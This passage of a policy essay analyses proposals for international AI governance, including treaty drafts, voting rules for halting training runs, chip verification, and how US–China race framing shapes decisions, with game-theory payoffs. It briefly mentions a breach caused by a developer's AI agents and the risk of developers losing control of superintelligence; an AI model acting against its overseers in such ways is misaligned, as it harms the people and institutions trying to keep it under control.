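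The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Its drafters admit the ban is controversial, but they need it because the computing required for a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could, without telling anyone, use 10²² operations to match a model that takes 10²⁴ to train today.

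The United States and China would form the agreement's first Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections. Other countries could join without a seat on the council. Enforcement would begin with sanctions and could end with sabotage or military strikes on data centres, including in countries that had never signed. A member could carry out a strike on its own, and the council would review it afterwards. If the United States or China had ordered the strike, it could apparently veto a finding against itself.

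Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist. They think it would exist if leaders believed that superintelligence carried even a 10% risk of human extinction. A leader who thought the risk was far lower, or who expected AI to prevent many deaths, would see this as demanding great sacrifices for a doubtful benefit.

### Who could halt a training run

The voting rule can decide whether a joint project is able to stop. Suppose five members, A to E, hold shares of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. Halfway through a training run, a test suggests that the model can attack power grids, and someone proposes a halt.

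| Rule | Smallest groups that can pass the halt | Smallest groups that can block it |
|---|---|---|
| One member, one vote, simple majority | Any three members | Any three members |
| Two-thirds of weighted votes | A and B (70%); A, C and D (75%); A, C and E (70%) | A alone; B and C (35%); B, D and E (35%) |
| Unanimity | All five | Any one member |

Under one member, one vote, C, D and E can stop the run with only 30% of the shares between them, even if A has paid for half of it. A would probably refuse to join on those terms. With weighted votes, nothing passes without A, but A can't pass anything alone. A and C together have 65%, just short of two-thirds, so they need D or E. Either is enough, so D has the same influence as E despite having paid twice as much. Under unanimity, E can keep the run going even if everyone else wants to stop it.

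These results reverse if the run stops automatically unless members vote to continue. A can then end the run alone under the two-thirds rule, and E can also do so under unanimity. The MIRI draft works this way for runs between its two limits, because either the American or the Chinese inspectors can refuse consent. Stopping by default is better for a body meant to prevent disasters, though a member could hold up a harmless run to win a concession on something else.

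Forethought's plan does not list halting a training run as a major decision, so the United States could apparently block a halt with its 52% of the vote. But the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If each leader could use them alone, New Zealand could stop a run that the United States had voted to continue.

### A small club or wide membership

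A small group of countries can agree faster and has to trust fewer people with secrets. Intelsat's interim agreements came only two years after Congress acted, partly because the United States kept the negotiations away from the UN, where it expected other countries to demand equal votes.

However, a ban's effectiveness depends on which countries it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. Wide membership also gives a say to countries that would suffer from an accident they had no part in causing.

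Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a compromise where many countries join the ban but few take part in the most sensitive research. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty similarly distinguished between countries with and without weapons. Nearly every country joined, but India refused because it considered the arrangement discriminatory, and later built a bomb.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would object to Taiwan signing an agreement as a state. For this reason, Forethought would leave Taiwan out of the founding group. The MIRI draft notes that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the non-proliferation treaty, and suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

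### Sites, theft and ownership

A single laboratory is easier to guard and inspect than several. MAGIC's laboratory would be cut off from the internet, in a neutral place such as Singapore, and its scientists would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives. But a single site gives one country physical control, and a single research group may overlook ideas that competing groups would find. Hausenloy and colleagues would also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Choosing a site can cause delay. ITER's members argued for about 18 months over whether to build in France or Japan.

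Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. If technically possible, the finished model would also be encrypted and divided among the founders, so that nobody could use it without the consent of two-thirds of them. This would protect the partners against both seizure by the United States and theft.

Each additional partner gives spies another route to a project's secrets. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* commented that a multinational project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and might be undesirable for that reason alone. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that the Manhattan Project kept its secret with 130,000 workers. It did keep the secret from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence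 details of the bomb's design. The best argument for a joint project is that private companies are not secure either, and a government-run site could impose precautions that company employees would not tolerate.

Security also affects who can own the results. CERN publishes its work, but a laboratory that published a frontier model would give it to everyone. Even safety research can be dangerous to share. Hausenloy and colleagues note that a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could make the largest models much stronger. They would therefore screen discoveries and share the harmless ones, such as medical advances, with all members. The project Forethought proposes would own its models and distribute profits mainly according to investment. That would attract money, but investors who expect a return would dislike a long pause.

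### How members could check computing use

A government that stopped its own companies would want proof that others had stopped too. Most proposals for verification concentrate on chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few factories can make them. The work has three parts:

1. **Count the chips.** Inspectors record new chips as they leave the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site.
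2. **Look for hidden chips.** Governments compare sales records with satellite images, electricity use and intelligence reports. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and allows up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours.
3. **Find out what the declared chips are doing.** Inspectors need to distinguish training from ordinary use. They would begin with physical access to the machines and later rely on tamper-resistant devices in the chips, which are still at an early stage.

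The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a method for the third part in 2023. Chips would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would later give inspectors a log of the whole run, and the inspectors would repeat a few short, randomly chosen stretches to check that the fingerprints matched. They could catch a developer that had hidden part of its training without having to repeat months of work.

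To enforce the MIRI draft's upper limit, inspectors would have to watch large sites constantly. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach that limit. A data centre with 100,000 of them, the number of chips planned for each EU gigafactory, could reach it in about seven hours at 40% of full speed, so monthly inspections could miss it. The same data centre would take nearly ten months to reach Forethought's higher limit. That would give inspectors far more time but also permit far more capable models.

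Training has also become harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, and much of this computing looks like the computing used to serve customers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that chip monitoring would become less effective if better models no longer required much larger training runs. They also warn that once a model can do most AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. The July signers thought the leading companies were already close to having such a model.

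Inspections under the MIRI draft also have a political weakness, because the Executive Council must approve each visit to a suspected site by consensus. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory, leaving the other to depend on its own intelligence agencies, as it does now. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, since an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its executive council vote to stop it.

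### Leaving, and the concentration of power

Countries are more willing to join a project they can leave, but easy exit makes restraint riskier for those that stay. Under the ITER agreement, any member except the EU, the host, may leave after the first ten years but must still pay its share of construction costs. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters. A country leaving to build superintelligence would refuse, and the others would then have to choose between using force and resuming the race. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty in 2003, tested a nuclear bomb three years later, and continued its program despite sanctions.

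Stronger mechanisms would take effect without the departing country's help. Scher and colleagues mention chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences, and switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters. But a hacker who gained control of such a switch could disable a country's AI systems, and few defence ministries would accept that risk.

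All of these designs except the European laboratory would also give a few people unusual power. Forethought considers this one of the main drawbacks of its own proposal. It still prefers a coalition of democracies to a purely American project, because each partner would fear domination by the others and insist on safeguards. That argument is weaker if one member holds 52% of the votes and half of the computers.

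The MIRI agreement creates no superintelligence for anyone to control, but it requires governments to track researchers and punish forbidden research. Its defenders answer that the present course could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of between one and ten people at a private company. They may be right, but a government could still use this surveillance against its critics. Independent courts and a narrow legal definition of forbidden research would help prevent this in the United States but would be much harder to secure in China.

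### What a US president could join

A president could cooperate with a European CERN for AI without new legislation, much as American agencies work with CERN, as long as the money came from existing research budgets. A president could also carry out the early stages of the MIRI plan through political commitments. These stages include a joint declaration with China, a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and advance notice of large training runs. To give that notice, the government would need companies to tell it about their runs.

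Forethought's project would need legislation from Congress, but not necessarily a treaty. The United States joined Intelsat through an executive agreement after Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act, and it joined ITER in a similar way after a 2005 energy law. A new statute would have to bar American companies from training large models outside the project and provide the American share of the funding. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A 52% American share would be $520 billion, about 1,100 times the Senate's draft budget for the Genesis Mission. Congress would also have to keep funding the project. In December 2007, about 13 months after the government signed the ITER agreement, Congress refused almost all of the American contribution for fiscal 2008.

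MAGIC and the MIRI agreement would need a statute to ban private training. They would also need a binding agreement, which a president would probably have to submit as a treaty if it also limited military systems. The closest model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved in 1997. The next year, Congress passed a law that applied the convention to private companies and required the government to get a warrant if a company refused an inspection. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar exception would ruin an AI agreement if either side used it often.

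The MIRI draft would raise further constitutional questions. The government might have to compensate companies for chips it took. A ban on publishing research could violate the First Amendment. The courts never settled that question for nuclear secrets, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how the hydrogen bomb works.

The head of the technical body could also immediately lower the training limit for up to 30 days, but American companies might not have to comply. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol were not law that US courts could enforce. Congress would therefore need to authorise an American agency to adopt each new limit, and the agency would have to act within days for an emergency change to have any effect.

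## How the idea of a race with China affects the use of these powers

A joint halt would require a US president to let American companies stop while they were ahead of Chinese ones. Many American politicians and executives reject this because they see AI development as a race that either the United States or China will win. They believe that the first country to build sufficiently powerful AI will gain a lasting advantage, and that a country that slows down will lose that advantage to its rival. People who believe this may want the government to fund AI or restrict exports, but they have little reason to want it to help companies slow down.

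### How governments and companies came to speak of a race

In July 2017 the Chinese government announced a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That September, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In March 2021 a US commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*.

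American politicians often cite a race with China to argue against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who quotes him in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), argues that officials and AI companies strategically use national security to justify giving up safety rules. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice".

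Companies have used the argument for other purposes too. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing in April 2018 included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. Neither claim is absurd, but both companies would have wanted the same policies even if China had no AI industry.

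The evidence that China is racing towards the same goal is also disputed. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that called for a new Manhattan Project in November 2024, told Reuters that China was racing towards artificial general intelligence. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied that the commission had offered hardly any evidence for this. Helberg later joined the State Department and led the creation of Pax Silica.

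### Amodei's case for slowing down and staying ahead

Dario Amodei wants the United States to slow down and keep its lead. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he called chip export controls "existentially important". His June 2026 essay compared a war between a country with powerful AI and one without it to marines fighting medieval swordsmen, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The essay also proposed a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny adversaries access to them.

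In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He thought coordinated pacing could provide that time without the United States losing its lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, to protect the lead, he asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He also wanted stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

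These policies are consistent if the lead is what lets companies be cautious. A company that is a year ahead, unlike one that is only a month ahead, can spend two months on extra tests without losing its lead. But China has to agree to the last of Amodei's three steps, and the other policies are meant to keep China behind.

Chinese officials noticed this immediately. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere. He also warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system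 and critical infrastructure, so Chinese officials also use a version of race framing.

China objects to slowing down because it objects to being kept behind. A pause that froze both countries' capabilities would preserve the American lead. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 defends every country's right to develop AI and opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups. When China's Commerce Ministry objected to US guidance on Huawei's chips in May 2025, a spokesperson said, "Tripping others won't make you run faster" (Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025)).

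But Chinese leaders have not rejected caution itself. Speaking of AI at the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that a driver needs reliable brakes before stepping on the accelerator. Chinese leaders might accept shared safety tests more readily than a shared limit on the pace of AI development, since tests would not lock any country into its current place in the race.

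Some people who share Amodei's concern about safety dislike how he talks about China. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi supports export controls but doubts that an aggressively adversarial framing leads to good outcomes. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would give it military dominance. A president deciding whether to allow a six-week delay would need answers to these questions, because the delay matters only if the advantage it puts at risk is large.

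### A game with two players

A simple game shows why beliefs about the prize matter. The United States and China each decide whether to pace or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each cell of the table lists the payoff to the United States first and the payoff to China second.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both pace, because they get the benefits of AI with less risk of disaster. If both race, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one races, it gets 3, because it wins but takes more risk than if both had paced, and the other gets nothing.

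Let *p* be the probability the US government assigns to China pacing. Pacing then gives the United States an average payoff of 4*p*, while racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is worthwhile when 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least two-thirds.

Now suppose American leaders think a lone racer would get 5, because the winner would dominate the world for decades. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for any probability *p*. Even if China were certain to pace, the United States would get 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing.

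Game theorists call the first version an assurance game, or stag hunt, and the second a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the choice facing companies and countries as a prisoner's dilemma, but some of the July signers may believe they are in an assurance game. If they expect an uncontrolled race to end badly even for the winner, they would not want to race alone.

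Describing AI development as a race with China changes the payoffs that leaders believe they face. If a lone racer gets 3 and a lone pacer gets 0, the United States has to be two-thirds sure that China will pace for pacing to be worthwhile. If leaders come to believe that a lone racer gets 3.5, they have to be 80% sure, and at 4 they have to be certain. Leaders can also come to fear second place more. If a lone pacer gets −2 and a lone racer still gets 3, they also have to be 80% sure.

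Verification instead changes how likely the United States thinks it is that China is pacing. If inspections raised that estimate from 50% to 80%, this would be enough to change the American decision in the first game but not in the second, where racing is better even if China is certain to be pacing.

An agreement could still work in the second game if breaking it were punished. Sanctions that took 2 away from a lone racer would cut its payoff from 5 back to 3. If the two countries played repeatedly, each could also punish cheating by racing in every later round. A cheater would gain 1 in the first round, getting 5 instead of 4, and lose 2 in every round after that. Cheating would then not leave a country better off as long as the chance of another round was at least one-third.

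Trump said in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. A leader who takes these statements literally would think that winning is final, and so would expect no later round and have no reason to fear punishment in it. If the advantage would last only until a rival copied the technology, as has happened with most recent AI models, the threat of punishment remains.

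### What researchers have added to the game

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents one of the earliest models of an AI race. In the model, teams differ in skill, and each chooses how careful to be. Being careful slows a team down. The fastest team builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster if the team was not careful enough. Each team also has a level of enmity, which is how much it would dislike a rival succeeding safely. More enmity leads to less care, and more teams can also increase the danger.

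The model's most surprising result is that information about rivals' progress can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is slightly behind can cut just enough safety work to overtake its rival. This complicates the case for openness between the United States and China. Detailed news of a rival's progress may increase the danger, though inspectors who report only whether a country is keeping an agreement may reduce it. However, teams in the model cannot make agreements, so its results apply more to a race without one.

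Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talking about a race carries dangers of its own, in addition to those of an actual race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites their work and similarly argues that a race, whether narrative or reality, makes precautions and dialogue between research groups less likely. Defenders of race framing can reply that Chinese and American companies already compete for customers and chips, and that describing this competition differently would not end it. But in the game, leaders who exaggerate the prize can make an agreement impossible even when the true payoffs would allow one.

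In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that winning a race to superintelligence would be worth much less than racers suppose. If superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming military power, as racers assume, a rival would have grounds to attack before it was finished. Its developers might also lose control of it, and the few people in charge could use it to end democracy at home. Given these dangers, the United States and China would each prefer to pace development if they trusted the other to do the same. A president could accept this argument and still race if he thought the risk of losing control was small or that China would cheat.

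In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of force to deter countries from racing alone. They expect countries to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, starting with cyberattacks on its training runs and possibly ending with strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and combine it with export controls and investment in chips. In game-theory terms, the threat lowers the payoff for racing alone, even if countries don't trust each other.

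Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, were sceptical of the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A government can see a missile launch, but it may not know whether a rival's training run is about to produce a decisive advantage or only a better chatbot. It might therefore strike too late, or start a war over a harmless model.

A more recent preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which The New Indian Express summarises, allows the leader and the laggard to have different incentives. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and doubts about whether the prize exists. There are four possible situations:

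- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.
- **Preemption:** both race.
- **Trust:** both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will exploit it.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it.

Amodei's plan assumes Subversion and relies on export controls to stop China from catching up. He discusses chips at some length in his September essay, but gives only a single sentence to exchanging information about incidents with China. In the model, however, Subversion ends when the laggard fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. By that reasoning, showing Chinese officials evidence from the Hugging Face breach could do more for pacing than another chip rule.

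American opponents of pacing AI development focus on verification. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, published in the partisan newsletter Dossier, argues that an agreement with China would slow down only the United States because nobody could check China's compliance. Nobody can yet measure the rate of AI self-improvement from outside. But in 1963, countries facing a similar problem banned the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance and still allowed underground tests. An AI agreement could likewise begin by covering what inspectors can count.

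### How far ahead American companies are

The size of the American lead determines how long US companies could slow down if China doesn't. Estimates of the lead differ partly because they measure different things. Stanford's AI Index compares how people rate the answers of the best chatbots. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks to measure how long Chinese models take to match American ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from the total computing power in each country. Trump and Amodei gave estimates in November 2026, Trump in a *60 Minutes* interview and Amodei in his second essay.

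| Source | American lead | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index, February 2025 | 1.7%, down from 9.3% in January 2024 | Ratings of the best chatbots |
| Astral Codex Ten | One to two years | Ten times as much computing power |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Seven months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Benchmark scores |
| Trump, in Arab48's account of the interview | About a year | Not specified |
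| Amodei, in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Models of leading companies |

The American lead in computing power is longer than the lead in models because Chinese developers can copy methods, distil American models and use chips abroad. Comparisons of released models can understate the American lead, since companies use their best models internally before selling them. None of these estimates supports the claim that China has caught up, or that the United States could stop development for years and stay ahead.

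Amodei's six-week delay would use up between about 12% and 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months, if Chinese companies kept up their pace. He also wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Each wait could use up between a sixth and a half of the lead. The actual loss of lead would be smaller, because companies could do other work while they waited, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from.

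In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks a domestic slowdown is far too short to make the risk very small. He expects safety research to take many years, much longer than the American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume their research, but as slowly as they could without losing.

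In the game, this means the United States accepts a payoff of zero for a while in the hope of raising the chance that China paces. Its lead over China limits how long it can do that. Amodei rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as he wrote in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Most safety rules would set the United States back far less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten considers their effect on the race so small that even its direction is uncertain. For example, if audits and tests took up 1% of American computing power, a tenfold advantage over China would shrink to 9.9-fold. Safety rules also often require better security against model theft, which could easily more than make up for that loss.

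### Public opinion and official language

The American public seems less persuaded by the race framing than its politicians are. In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults in the spring of 2025, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Most also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. People can therefore want the United States to lead and still support rules, although Gallup asked about slower development in general, not about falling behind China.

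*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked American voters and AI experts how likely it was that an arms race would lead to a direct military conflict with China within a decade or two, and how much damage such a conflict would do. Across the 18 risks in the survey, voters were more worried than experts and more in favour of slower development. Both groups preferred international oversight to control by companies or national governments.

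In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested whether the framing itself changes opinions. They surveyed 2,000 American adults, some of whom read a nationalist message about AI competition with China, a warning about an arms race or an appeal to common humanity. The respondents then rated two statements, one for more investment in military AI and one for cooperation with China. The messages changed their views very little. But the survey predates modern chatbots, and one short text is a weak substitute for years of speeches. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate against common threats, though he acknowledges that the study did not test political leaders.

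Chinese opinion is more favourable to AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans, though the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. In 2023 the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing asked several hundred people about the call for a six-month pause on training larger models. Only about 27% supported the pause, but more than 90% wanted a safety and ethics framework for every large model. Neither survey shows much public pressure on China's government to slow down.

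Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI published over seven years. They reported in 2020 that a growing number described a competition, but that these articles were a shrinking share of AI coverage. Article counts are weak evidence of what officials believe.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was racing the United States to superintelligence. China's official plans focus more on using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the company's ultimate goal. Officials could also adopt that goal without announcing it, so the evidence should make Americans less confident that there is a race, but it doesn't rule one out.

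### What Trump and Clayton said in 2026

Trump dismissed the dangers of AI for much of the autumn. In September he told Nvidia's Jensen Huang, over speakerphone at a Los Angeles conference, that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax" and that people who spread them might be helping China. The Korea Times reports that he also called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy".

Trump sounded more flexible in the *60 Minutes* interview, which CBS broadcast shortly after Democrats won both houses of Congress. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, and he was willing to work with Democrats on them. But he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). In the game's terms, his concern was the payoff to a lone pacer, which would rule out a long halt that China did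 not join but not most audits or tests.

Trump was wrong to claim that "China has no guardrails" (Financial Express's *'China has no guardrails'*). Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass security assessments and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public, though these rules mostly concern content and do not limit training. Trump came closer to the truth in a FOX News interview, where he described Xi Jinping as China's guardrail (Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*). Xi's control would help China keep a promise to pace AI development.

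On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost entirely positive but needed care. He said the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation or anything else meant to control and stifle the technology, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of his meeting with Xi, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The two positions are compatible if he objects to a global regulator but not to a deal between the two presidents.

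Jay Clayton, the chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has also stressed the risk of not being first. If the Force's February report lists losing the lead as a risk of AI, it could recommend faster development as a safety measure.

### Which powers the framing blocks

The idea of a race with China has not blocked every use of state power over AI companies. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two of the most capable American models. Trump has boasted of acting against the company, telling FOX News, "We shut them down fast." Yeni Şafak connects that remark with Anthropic's exclusion from government contracts, which a federal judge had ruled illegal. In the same interview, Trump said the United States was winning against China.

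The idea of a race with China seems to favour some government powers over others. The government has funded the Genesis Mission and restricted exports of chips and models, but it has not sponsored a voluntary agreement on pacing or supported an antitrust waiver. The clearest example is its response to two requests in Amodei's September essay. Nine weeks after he asked for a crackdown on Chinese access to data centres abroad, the Commerce Department restricted that access. By early December, the government had still not granted the antitrust waiver he requested for American companies. The department may have had its own reasons for the restriction, but the government met only the request that would slow China.

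The idea of a race with China explains only part of US policy. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, which makes little sense if the first country to build powerful AI wins everything. Commercial interests and the wider trade talks evidently mattered too. The administration's refusal to support a waiver may owe as much to the antitrust officials' suspicion of large companies as to the race with China.

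This summer's incidents changed the companies more than the government. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios. The administration then proposed an incident channel to China and obtained the White House Accord, but neither slows AI development. Trump accepted the idea of guardrails only in November, after an election defeat that could explain his change of tone as well as the incidents could.

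The incidents could still change the payoffs if they convinced both governments that racing was worse than they had thought. In the first version of the game, reducing the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 lowers the required confidence from two-thirds to one-half. But the Hugging Face breach involved an American developer's agents and an American victim, so Chinese officials could reasonably see it as evidence that American companies are careless, not that their own models pose the same danger.

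Even someone who expects China to cheat has a reason to fund verification research, because better tools for detecting hidden training would show American officials how close the race is. Officials could also use the tools to enforce export controls. A president who refused to discuss pacing AI development could therefore fund this research to help win the race, and a later president could use it in negotiations.
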